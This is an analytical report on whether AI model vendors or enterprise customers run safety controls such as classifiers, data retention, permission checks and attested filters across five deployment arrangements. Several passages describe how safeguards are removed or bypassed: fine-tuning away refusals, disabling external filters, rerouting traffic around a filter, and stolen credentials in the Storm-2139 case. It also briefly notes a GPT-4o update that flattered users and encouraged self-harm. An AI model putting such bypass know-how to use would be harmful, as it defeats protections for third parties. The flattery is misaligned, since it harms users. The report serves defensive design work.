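# Vendor-side and customer-side enforcement of AI safety controls in enterprise deployment

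## The parties, the deployment arrangements and the controls

Most organizations that use a large AI model rent or download one built by a specialist company, then use it on their own documents, code and customer enquiries. Safety controls are the software and contract terms used to refuse dangerous requests, limit what the model may do with the tools it can reach, and look for misuse. Enforcement is vendor-side when the company that made the model runs a control, and customer-side when the organization using the model runs it. The choice affects who can switch a control off, who sees confidential data and who is responsible for a failure.

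An enterprise deployment has four parties. The vendor trains the model and supplies it, either directly or through a cloud host. The vendors mentioned most often below are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, runs a vendor's model on its own infrastructure for customers. The customer is the organization that deploys the model in its own work or products, and the end user is the employee or member of the public who types the request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, divides the parties similarly and adds the fine-tuner, who trains a finished model further on new examples. In an enterprise, the fine-tuner is usually a team inside the customer.

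### Five ways to deploy a model

- The vendor's own API (application programming interface, the address to which the customer's software sends requests). The vendor runs the model and the customer receives only its answers.
- A vendor's model resold by a cloud host, which runs a copy on its own machines. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region.
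- A private or government cloud. A cloud host runs the vendor's model in an environment reserved for one customer or one class of customers, such as government agencies.
- A vendor's model on hardware at the customer's site. The model stays proprietary, but the machines stand in the customer's building.
- Open weights run by the customer. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

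Product names are a poor guide to which of these arrangements a customer has bought. With Claude Platform on AWS, the customer signs in through AWS and pays AWS, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* lists Anthropic as the operator of the whole stack. Microsoft's catalog labels one version of Claude "Hosted on Azure", but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates that version on Microsoft's machines. Google Cloud sells an "Anthropic managed" and a "Google managed" version of Claude, and the data processor (the party that handles the customer's data on its behalf) differs between them. For enforcement, who operates the service matters more than where it runs or who bills for it. Anthropic's service on Azure is therefore in the same category as the vendor's own API, while an open-weight model rented through Bedrock is in the category of services run by the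 cloud host.

### The controls, and which of them travel with the weights

A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, and it is part of the model's weights rather than separate software. A classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs and can block or flag them. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5 for all customers and, for a small group, Claude Mythos 5, "the same model without those safety classifiers". Anthropic could ship the same weights as two products because the classifiers are separate from them.

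A permission check tests whether a given user or agent may take a given action on a given resource, such as deleting a file. (An agent here is a model that acts through tools over many steps with little supervision.) Monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, usually in stored prompts, outputs and classifier scores. It is needed because some misuse looks harmless one request at a time and shows up only as a pattern, as Anthropic argues in *Covered Models*. Account vetting decides who gets access at all. Anthropic, for example, reserves the Mythos models for approved partners. A usage policy is a set of contract terms on permitted uses, and it cannot block a prohibited use unless another control enforces it.

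Of these controls, only the trained refusal is built into the weights. Classifiers, permission checks, monitoring and vetting stay with whoever operates the system around the model, and a usage policy accompanies the weights only as a license that someone would have to enforce in court. A vendor that hands over usable weights therefore gives up the platform controls and keeps only the trained refusal, which the recipient can remove. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms against different adversaries and concluded that fine-tuning removes the ones inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist.

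### Decision points and enforcement points

Access-control engineers settled on a vocabulary for this long before language models. The 2024 draft of version 4.0 of the Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), a standard language for writing access rules from the standards body OASIS, separates four roles. A policy administration point creates the rules. A policy information point supplies facts, such as the user's job title. A policy decision point evaluates the rules against those facts and returns a decision such as "permit" or "deny", and a policy enforcement point requests that decision and enforces it. *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the enforcement point a command to open or shut the connection. NIST allows these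 components to run on the organization's premises or as a cloud service, so the model does not require one organization to own them all.

A blocking classifier fits the scheme well because the classifier is the decision point and the API server is the enforcement point. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the API returns a block as an ordinary successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason and a field naming the category. Trained refusals fit badly because the same weights produce both the decision and the refusal. An administrator has no rule to inspect or edit, and can't tell from the logs whether the vendor intended a refusal or training produced it by accident.

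A control's location limits what it can check. NIST gives the example of an airport, where everyone past the security gate counts as screened, and notes that a checkpoint cannot apply further policy beyond its own place in the flow of traffic. A vendor's classifier can check the text that crosses the vendor's API, but not what a customer's agent does afterwards with the customer's own database password. The customer's permission check can examine that action, but it has no information about similar requests from other accounts. Microsoft's guidance on sharing responsibility with customers likewise puts one safety system at the platform that runs the model and another at the application built on it.

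XACML can resolve conflicts between policies with a rule called deny-overrides, which returns "deny" if any applicable rule does. Checks that different parties run one after another have the same effect, even though nobody chose that rule, because a request that one party blocks never reaches the next. A customer can therefore add prohibitions to the vendor's but cannot cancel one of the vendor's unless the vendor has built a switch to allow it.

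### Five questions inside "who enforces?"

With those roles apart, the question "who enforces the safety rules?" turns out to contain at least five:

1. Who writes the rule?
2. Who runs the check?
3. Who can change or disable it?
4. Who holds the records?
5. Who reviews alerts and acts on them?

The recent history of Amazon Bedrock is good evidence that responsibility for setting a rule, keeping the records and reviewing them can change separately. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described fully automated detection, with no storage of prompts or outputs and no human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, customers who wanted the model had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since retired that arrangement.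 According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the data for up to 30 days, does the human review itself and shares no content with Anthropic. Anthropic still sets the requirement as a condition of access.

### One request through the five arrangements

An engineer at an insurance company might ask an AI agent to write a working exploit for a flaw in the company's payment server and run it against a test copy. This is ordinary defensive work, but the written request looks just like an attacker's.

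On the vendor's own API, with Claude Fable 5.1, the request goes to Anthropic. Anthropic's real-time classifiers score it and may block it. If they let it pass, the model may still decline because of its training. If the model does write the exploit and asks to run it, the command travels back to the insurer, because Anthropic's Bash tool, through which the model issues commands to a computer, is software that Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists as running in the customer's environment. The insurer's own permission check then decides whether the command reaches the test server. That last step is the same in all five arrangements, as long as the agent acts on the customer's systems through the customer's tools. (Anthropic also offers a sandbox on its own side for running code, and there it controls the machine.)

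After answering a prompt, Anthropic keeps the prompt and the answer for 30 days, and automated systems assess them. If those systems flag the session, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the vendor stores nothing after answering. An insurer with such an agreement gets an error message instead of an answer unless Anthropic has authorized an exception or the insurer switches on retention for one workspace. OpenAI runs a comparable system on its API. It logs prompts, responses and classifier outputs for up to 30 days by default, approves exemptions case by case, and may withdraw a model from an exempted customer's arrangement after written notice. Exempted customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

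On Bedrock, the insurer's software signs the request with AWS credentials, and Bedrock first compares the customer's retention mode with the minimum the model requires. The customer chooses the mode for its account or project, and the options range from no retention, through the model's default, to human review by AWS. Fable 5.1 requires the human-review mode, so a request from an account set to "none" fails. AWS describes this as customer control, which is accurate in a narrow sense, because the customer's administrators can forbid retention across the whole organization, but they then lose access to Fable 5.1. A model with a lower minimum, such as Claude Opus 4.8, leaves no stored data under any setting.

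If the modes match, the blocking classifiers for cybersecurity and life-sciences content run, and AWS stores the traffic. Under the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS staff may read what the classifiers flagged, and AWS may email the insurer for an explanation and suspend its access if it does not reply or comply. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the model. Anthropic still decides which customers qualify for zero retention.

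Other hosts divide the work differently. On Azure, Microsoft writes many of the rules as well as enforcing them. If the insurer had rented an OpenAI model there, Microsoft's own guardrails and abuse-detection models would have screened the request. Microsoft's systems and staff check prompts and outputs for breaches of its terms, and customers need its approval to modify the filters or the abuse monitoring. Treatment can also vary by model on a single platform. AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but not for open-weight ones such as gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because monitoring does little to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download.

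Deployment in a private or government cloud starts with the same route. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest authorization for unclassified cloud systems, or the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5 for sensitive unclassified data. AWS is then both the operator and the sole data processor. The environment restricts which staff and networks can reach the machines, so the vendor can see less and has fewer controls it can turn on or off. Controls may also differ between a host's ordinary and special regions, as AWS warns for its European Sovereign Cloud. If the environment has no outside connection, someone inside it has to read the alerts.

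When the vendor's model runs on hardware at the insurer's site, the request never leaves the building. The model's trained refusal still works, but the vendor's classifier works only as long as the insurer's administrators leave it running, because whoever controls a machine can normally stop a process or route traffic around it. Attested hardware could change that by giving the vendor signed proof of what software is running. Without it, the vendor depends on its contract and on whatever reports the insurer sends.

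Finally, the insurer could run open weights itself. It does not need its own data center, because Microsoft will place a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines whose infrastructure the customer manages. The only vendor control in this arrangement is the refusal behavior trained into the model, which the insurer's team can remove by fine-tuning. The insurer decides whether to add classifiers, logs or reviewers.

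The table below covers content rules and monitoring. It omits permission checks on the customer's own systems, which the customer runs in every arrangement. The rows for the vendor's API and the cloud host follow the terms for Fable 5.1. The private-cloud row extrapolates from Bedrock's terms, and the on-site row is inferred from who controls the machines. A negotiated contract could change either of these last two rows.

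| Arrangement | Who writes the rule? | Who runs the check? | Who can change or disable it? | Who holds the records? | Who reviews alerts and acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own API | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor; the customer can ask for a retention exemption | Vendor, normally for 30 days | Vendor |
| Vendor's model resold by a cloud host (Bedrock) | Vendor, plus the host's own terms | Host | Vendor decides on retention exemptions; the customer can accept the terms or forgo the model | Host, for up to 30 days | Host, which can suspend access |
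| Private or government cloud | Vendor and host, plus the requirements of the customer or its government | Host | Host, within its agreements with vendor and customer | Host, inside the reserved environment | Host, or the customer's cleared staff if the contract says so |
| Vendor's model at the customer's site | Vendor, through training, supplied software and license | Customer's machines, with the vendor's software | Customer in practice, unless the hardware prevents it | Customer | Customer; the vendor acts only through the contract |
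| Open weights run by the customer | Vendor for the trained refusal, customer for the rest | Customer | Customer | Customer, if it keeps any | Customer |

Each row averages over several controls, which can differ from one another. Anthropic has offered some eligible customers temporary zero retention with Fable 5.1, while keeping its usage policy and real-time classifiers in force for all traffic. Blocking therefore continues at full strength, but there are no routine records to search for patterns. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's planned replacement, which splits monitoring between the two parties. The customer can hold the records and encryption keys, Anthropic's automated systems search the records, and the customer's staff review what the search flags.

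## Tamperability: who can switch a control off

Most of the case for vendor-side enforcement depends on who can change or disable the check, which is one of those five questions. When the vendor's classifier runs at a customer's site, the vendor has to trust the administrators to leave it running and hope that nobody else gets administrator rights.

### Tampering, evasion and misconfiguration

Tamperability is how easily a given person can disable, alter or route around a control that someone else relies on. It depends on the person as well as the control. The insurer's security team can turn off the filter it runs on a locked-down server at any time, but the insurance engineer who asked for an exploit cannot.

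Evasion is a different failure. The control runs as designed, and somebody gets past it by disguising the request. In a misconfiguration, nobody switched the control on, or somebody set it up wrongly, usually without meaning any harm. The remedies differ too. A better classifier reduces evasion, and safer defaults reduce misconfiguration, but neither stops an administrator who wants the control gone. Moving the control to a machine the administrator can't reach does stop that, though it does little about evasion. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that models got better at resisting attacks during 2025, yet sophisticated attackers still bypassed safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A filter faces disguised requests wherever it runs. (How well vendors' classifiers cope with them is a matter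 for the section on refusal rules.)

### The reference monitor

The classic standard for a control that resists tampering comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a "malicious user" with a legitimate account, who was already past the defenses against outsiders and could write programs that attacked the operating system from within.

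Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read, change or run something, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. In the vocabulary of access control, it is a decision point and an enforcement point in one. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamperproof. If a user can alter it, its answers are worthless.
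- The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The hardware of the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the period, confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system suspended that confinement while working on the user's behalf, so memory access was not always checked. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor didn't work either, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

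AI safety controls vary in how well they meet Anderson's three requirements: a control must always run, be tamperproof and be small enough to verify. A classifier on the vendor's API screens every request as long as the API is the only route to the model, and customers cannot alter it. A trained refusal is always present, but anyone who holds the weights can alter it. Both are neural networks too large to verify, so testers can only attack them and count the failures. Anderson wrote that if a "tiger team" (a group that tries to break in) fails, the only conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. A permission check has the best chance of meeting all three requirements, because an engineer can write its rules in a few explicit lines.

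The reference monitor also assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that someone physically protects the machine, and that the communications lines are secure. Any of these assumptions can fail in an AI deployment. A vendor whose model runs in the customer's building has no physical control of the machine. If a thief has a customer's access key, the vendor's machines may work correctly and still serve the thief.

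### Client-side enforcement as a known weakness

Leaving a check on the other party's machine is a recognized mistake in software engineering. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes a server that relies on the client (the program on the user's side) to run a mechanism meant to protect the server. In MITRE's example, the client checks the user's password and then sends a command to change an address. The server doesn't verify the password itself, so an attacker can edit the client to skip the check.

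MITRE advises repeating on the server every security check that the client performs. The client-side checks are still useful because they give honest users quick feedback, and if the server receives input that the client should have rejected, that is a sign that somebody has tampered with the client. Relying on client-side checks alone is still a common mistake. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 285 recorded vulnerabilities of this kind, including one in a product from the security company Fortinet.

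The analogy with AI models is imperfect. When a customer runs open weights on its own machines, requests don't pass through a vendor's server, so the vendor has nowhere to repeat the check. The vendor's rule also protects different people, mostly outsiders such as the owner of another company's payment server.

For permission checks the roles reverse, because the customer's database needs protecting and the AI agent is the client that might misbehave. The check on deleting a customer's records therefore belongs on the customer's side, by the same principle that puts a misuse classifier on the vendor's machines.

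### The argument for vendor-side checks

The case for running misuse checks at the vendor comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls a machine controls the software that runs on it.
2. Some customers, insiders or intruders will want the control off.
3. Checks against those people must therefore run on a machine they do not control.

The logic is sound, but each step is true only within limits, and the limits decide how far the argument reaches.

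### Does control of the machine give control of the safeguards?

When a safety control is separate software, whoever owns the machine it runs on can nearly always switch it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The main exception is confidential computing, which uses hardware that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A later section covers it.

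Retraining can remove safeguards inside the weights, but it might cost too much or damage the model so badly that nobody would bother. If so, a vendor could hand over the weights and still keep some control.

Researchers often measure durability in training steps. Each step adjusts the weights slightly using a batch of examples. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands of training examples or more, but Casper and colleagues looked at tests by other teams and found that the best safeguards lasted only several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

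*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, against nine kinds of modification. For each pairing of model and modification, it searched for the most damaging settings that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is not much of a threat. It then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied.

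All 21 models scored above 0.74 after their worst modification. Hardening lowered one model's worst-case score by 0.12, but it had already cut that model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, which few customers would accept. Hossain and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to modify as the small ones.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, rather than working on its refusals, gave a more durable safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying what they removed from the training text. They used a list of keywords to flag documents about biology that could be put to dangerous use. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a classifier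 to readmit some harmless ones late in training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge, after discarding questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They knew much less of this material and did no worse on unrelated subjects. They remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, more than ten times what the older methods withstood. Ordinary training on unrelated text didn't weaken this resistance, but it quickly undid the leading rival method.

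This is the best evidence that a vendor can build something into the weights that a customer can't simply remove. It has three limits that matter in an enterprise:

- A filtered model can still use information that somebody puts in front of it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied information, and companies routinely connect models to documents and search.
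- The full attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs (the chips used to train models). That is a severe test by the standards of the field, but a determined company could afford far more.
- Filtering suits knowledge that customers can do without. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole scientific fields and poorly for habits such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can separate offensive from defensive cybersecurity. The insurance engineer needs skills that are useful for both.

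When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model of August 2025, it assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who had expert staff, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The resulting version refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept the original's score on a difficult science benchmark.

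OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Overall, the modified model still fell short of o3, a proprietary model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, it added little to what the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 could already do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field.

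OpenAI's release decision therefore relied on what the model could not do even without its refusals. That reasoning gets weaker as models improve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only 6 to 12 months, and vendors were already reporting in 2025 that their proprietary models were nearing critical thresholds. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release. A customer choosing among open-weight models will usually have no estimate of how dangerous each one becomes after someone modifies it.

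The difference in how thoroughly the training data was filtered plausibly explains why the two biology results seem inconsistent. OpenAI thinned out the biology in gpt-oss's training data by only roughly halving several datasets, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their strictest filter flagged. However, the models also differed greatly in size and training.

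So the first premise holds for filters and refusals, but only partly for missing knowledge, because the customer has no switch that gives the model knowledge it never learned.

### Who would want the control off?

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. A company can therefore get such a model without the skill to make one. The figure counts uploads, so it doesn't show how many businesses use these models, or how many of those have a defensible reason such as security testing.

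Accidents are probably the more common problem inside a company. Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. An insurer's team could train a model on claims letters and weaken its refusals without noticing. The hardening methods may still help here. Against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and little harmful data, one carefully tuned method cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another.

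The largest survey of self-hosted models also found more carelessness than sabotage. *Silent Brothers*, from the security company SentinelLABS, describes a search run with Censys, a firm that scans the internet, for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting exposes it to the internet.

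Over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. About 48% advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software as well as write text. The researchers rated the combination of tools, public exposure and weak authentication as the most serious risk they found.

The headline number is somewhat inflated because it is a running total, and the scans caught 36% of the machines only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* gives a similar figure of 21,100 for a single day in about September 2025. The machines are also not a sample of enterprises, since many sat on home and telecom networks, and the researchers could not classify the network of nearly a fifth of them.

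At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1% of the total, ran standard instructions that explicitly told the model to drop its safety rules. This count is a lower bound because the survey covered only the instructions that the machines disclosed. For the rest, the survey is mainly evidence of misconfiguration, in which somebody put a model on the open internet with no vendor or host monitoring its use.

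None of this shows that a typical enterprise customer wants to disable safety controls. But if one successful misuse could do very serious harm, the vendor has to plan for the worst customer it might have, much as Anderson planned for a malicious user among mostly loyal Air Force staff. This reasoning gives the vendor little ground for reserving the power to switch off a control that guards against lesser harms, such as an off-color joke from a chatbot.

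### Does running the check elsewhere solve the problem?

A party other than the vendor can run the check. To guard against the insurer's engineer, the insurer's own security team can run it on a server that the engineer doesn't administer. To guard against the insurer as a whole, a cloud host can run it. Commercial technology already exists for most of the twenty mechanisms that Ansari rated, but Ansari finds them ready only where the deployer (whoever serves the model) cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, which could lie about which model it is running.

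Controls that run on the vendor's servers can also fail when an attacker uses a customer's valid credentials. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it tracks as Storm-2139 over abuse of the Azure OpenAI Service, where Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, the group took customers' credentials from publicly available sources and used them to get into AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that members altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for producing harmful material, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

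The group got around Microsoft's safeguards even though they ran on Microsoft's own infrastructure. Microsoft's account mentions both bypassed safeguards and altered services, so the case mixes evasion with something closer to tampering. In Anderson's terms, the failure began with user identification, which the reference monitor relies on but does not perform. A vendor-side check therefore still depends on the customer keeping its keys secret. If a host has approved looser filters for a customer, anyone who steals that customer's key may get them too. Detecting a stolen key from how it is used is part of monitoring, which is covered in a separate section.

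A person whom the vendor blocks may also switch to a different model. The International AI Safety Report puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading proprietary ones. On that estimate, a vendor-side check mainly protects against whatever the vendor's model can do that the best open-weight model can't yet. That protection may still be very valuable, because defenders have had the least time to prepare for the newest abilities, but it lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

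Vendor-side enforcement has a clear advantage after a failure. Following the Storm-2139 lawsuit, the court allowed Microsoft to seize a domain connected with the operation, and Microsoft later named four defendants, as TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reported. A host can also cancel a stolen key, and a vendor can withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But OpenAI can't recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose downloads Casper and colleagues put at more than 3 million a month.

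## Running the vendor's controls on the customer's hardware

A vendor can keep some control over a model at a customer's site through confidential computing, which uses processors that encrypt part of the machine's memory and block outside access to it, even by the administrator. For example, a vendor can ship a server to an insurer with the model's weights encrypted and release the key only if the server proves that it is running software the vendor approved. If that software includes the vendor's filter, the insurer cannot use the model without the filter.

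Products on sale since 2025 use most of this technology, but their makers advertise it mainly as protection for the weights and the customer's data. Neither protection guarantees that the filter works.

### From start-up to a running model

Jaiswal (2026), in *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, sets out the sequence as the security company Fortanix sells it. With some detail from the research literature, it runs as follows:

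1. The vendor encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The copy that reaches the insurer is useless without it.
2. As the protected area starts up, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads there. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the original. Engineers call this one the measurement.
3. The processor puts the measurement into an attestation report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. On a server with Nvidia GPUs, the GPU adds a report of its own.
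4. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the value the vendor expects. It can also send a random number that the report must contain, so that nobody can replay an old report.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key to the protected area. If anything differs, the key stays where it is and the model doesn't run. Fortanix's version has no manual override.
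6. The weights decrypt inside the protected area and the model starts answering. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the links between processor and GPU and from one GPU to another, so prompts and weights never cross the server in readable form.

The attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on protecting the services that relay requests to AI models, states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A measurement is reassuring only if somebody has audited the source code and can rebuild exactly the same software from it.

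### Gemini on the customer's premises

Google sells its Gemini models for use in customers' buildings through Google Distributed Cloud. The air-gapped version has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies, while the connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). The air-gapped version of Gemini went on general sale in August 2025, and *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that this version now offers Gemini 3.5 Flash.

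For the connected version, Google Cloud's documentation specifies a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia GPUs. The customer buys and maintains the server, a Google technician installs the software on site, and Google manages the software afterwards. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts. The server must also send Google a heartbeat, a regular signal over the internet that renews the attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. Google could presumably use the same mechanism to stop a customer's model on purpose, although the documentation presents it only as an integrity check.

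In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale announced a Gemini appliance, also a Dell server with eight GPUs, for its own data centers or a customer's building. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the model sits only in volatile memory, so cutting the power erases it. He said that if someone interferes with the confidential-computing protection, the machine switches off and records a marker, and the customer has to send it back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. The article reports no outside test of these claims and doesn't explain how a disconnected machine gets its model back after an ordinary power cut.

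Driggers described an appliance cut off from the internet and from Google's cloud, and Cirrascale's announcement, *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026), also offers "fully air-gapped deployments". Google's documentation for a very similar Dell server, however, requires a constant internet connection. The appliance may use a different attestation arrangement, but one machine can't both run disconnected and shut down after 30 minutes without a heartbeat. A buyer should ask which of the two the appliance does, because that determines whether Google can still switch the model off.

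It is even less clear which safety filters are included. In its ordinary cloud, Google Cloud runs two kinds of filter separately from the model. Fixed filters block output such as child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. Configurable filters, which are off by default, cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A filter doesn't need a network, since it can run on the same server as the model. But Google's documentation for the connected version and its terms for the air-gapped one don't list which filters come installed.

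The launch coverage doesn't settle whether Google's safety filters run on the customer's hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) mentioned "built-in safety tools" that detect harmful content. The Chinese version of Google's announcement presents filtering as something customers might use Gemini for, not as a check on Gemini itself. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* make customers who modify or disable safety filters, "if permitted" by the service, solely responsible for any output afterward, which suggests that customers may be able to turn off at least some filters. The model's trained refusal is the only safeguard that surely works at a disconnected site.

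### Three separate guarantees

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* offers protection for "model weights and prompt data in use". Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, adds that model owners can guard against "unauthorized access or tampering". A hurried buyer, or a regulator, could take this to mean that the safety controls are tamperproof too. There are three different guarantees here:

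- The customer cannot copy the weights.
- The vendor cannot read the customer's data.
- The customer cannot remove the safety check.

Suppose the insurer's server holds the weights in protected memory, and a filter runs as an ordinary program in front of the model. An administrator changes one network setting so that the engineer's software contacts the model directly. The first two guarantees still hold, because the weights are encrypted and the vendor can't see any prompts, but the third fails because the filter no longer checks anything.

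To get the third guarantee, the vendor has to put the filter inside the measured software. Altering the filter then changes the measurement, and the vendor's service withholds the key. Every request must also pass through the filter, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, so the software in the protected area should have no other way to accept prompts, even for testing or maintenance.

The insurer can undo this arrangement without touching the filter's code, by changing settings or retraining the model. If the filter reads its blocking threshold from a file that the insurer can edit after start-up, the insurer could make the filter let everything through without changing the measurement. The vendor has to measure the settings too, or hard-code them. And if the product lets customers fine-tune the model, the insurer could weaken the trained refusals without seeing the weights. Google's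 air-gapped terms provide for fine-tuned versions of Google models, but they don't specify whether customers can fine-tune Gemini there.

Google already sells a gateway for on-premises models where such a filter could go. Sambi describes it as routing requests, balancing load, managing quotas and logging every call, but doesn't list filtering. If Google added a filter to the gateway, the gateway would have to be part of the measured software and the only route to the model.

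The guarantee about the customer's data also needs more than encryption. Jaiswal argues that the boundary that keeps the customer from accessing the weights also stops the vendor's software from sending out the customer's data. Attestation alone can't establish that, because it would confirm that the vendor's approved software was running even if that software contained a hidden logging function. The insurer needs to inspect the software or control its outgoing traffic. Controlling traffic is easy at an air-gapped site and harder where the product needs a constant connection to the vendor.

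Enforcement doesn't conflict with privacy here, at least for blocking, because a filter in the protected area can read the engineer's prompt and block it without sending the vendor any information.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of an attested safety check, built for a slightly different problem. A developer runs an AI agent as an online service and claims that a guardrail, a filter on what the agent reads, writes or does, checks every response. Users can't verify the claim, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's private instructions.

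Their solution is an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail and handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The wrapper starts inside a protected area on Amazon's cloud, where the platform measures it, and only then loads the private agent. For each response, the platform signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the prompt and response. A user can check that the measurement matches the public code and that the hash matches the conversation. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes the general technique, proof of execution, which ties the evidence to the code that ran and to its particular input and output, whereas ordinary attestation covers only the state of the software.

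Jin and colleagues tested whether their system could detect tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, the report in a hundred, and the response in another hundred. Verification caught every attempt. The protection slowed responses by 34% on average, and signing a report added about a tenth of a second. It also required a much larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of about one cent. That extra cost would hardly matter to an insurer already paying for eight-GPU servers.

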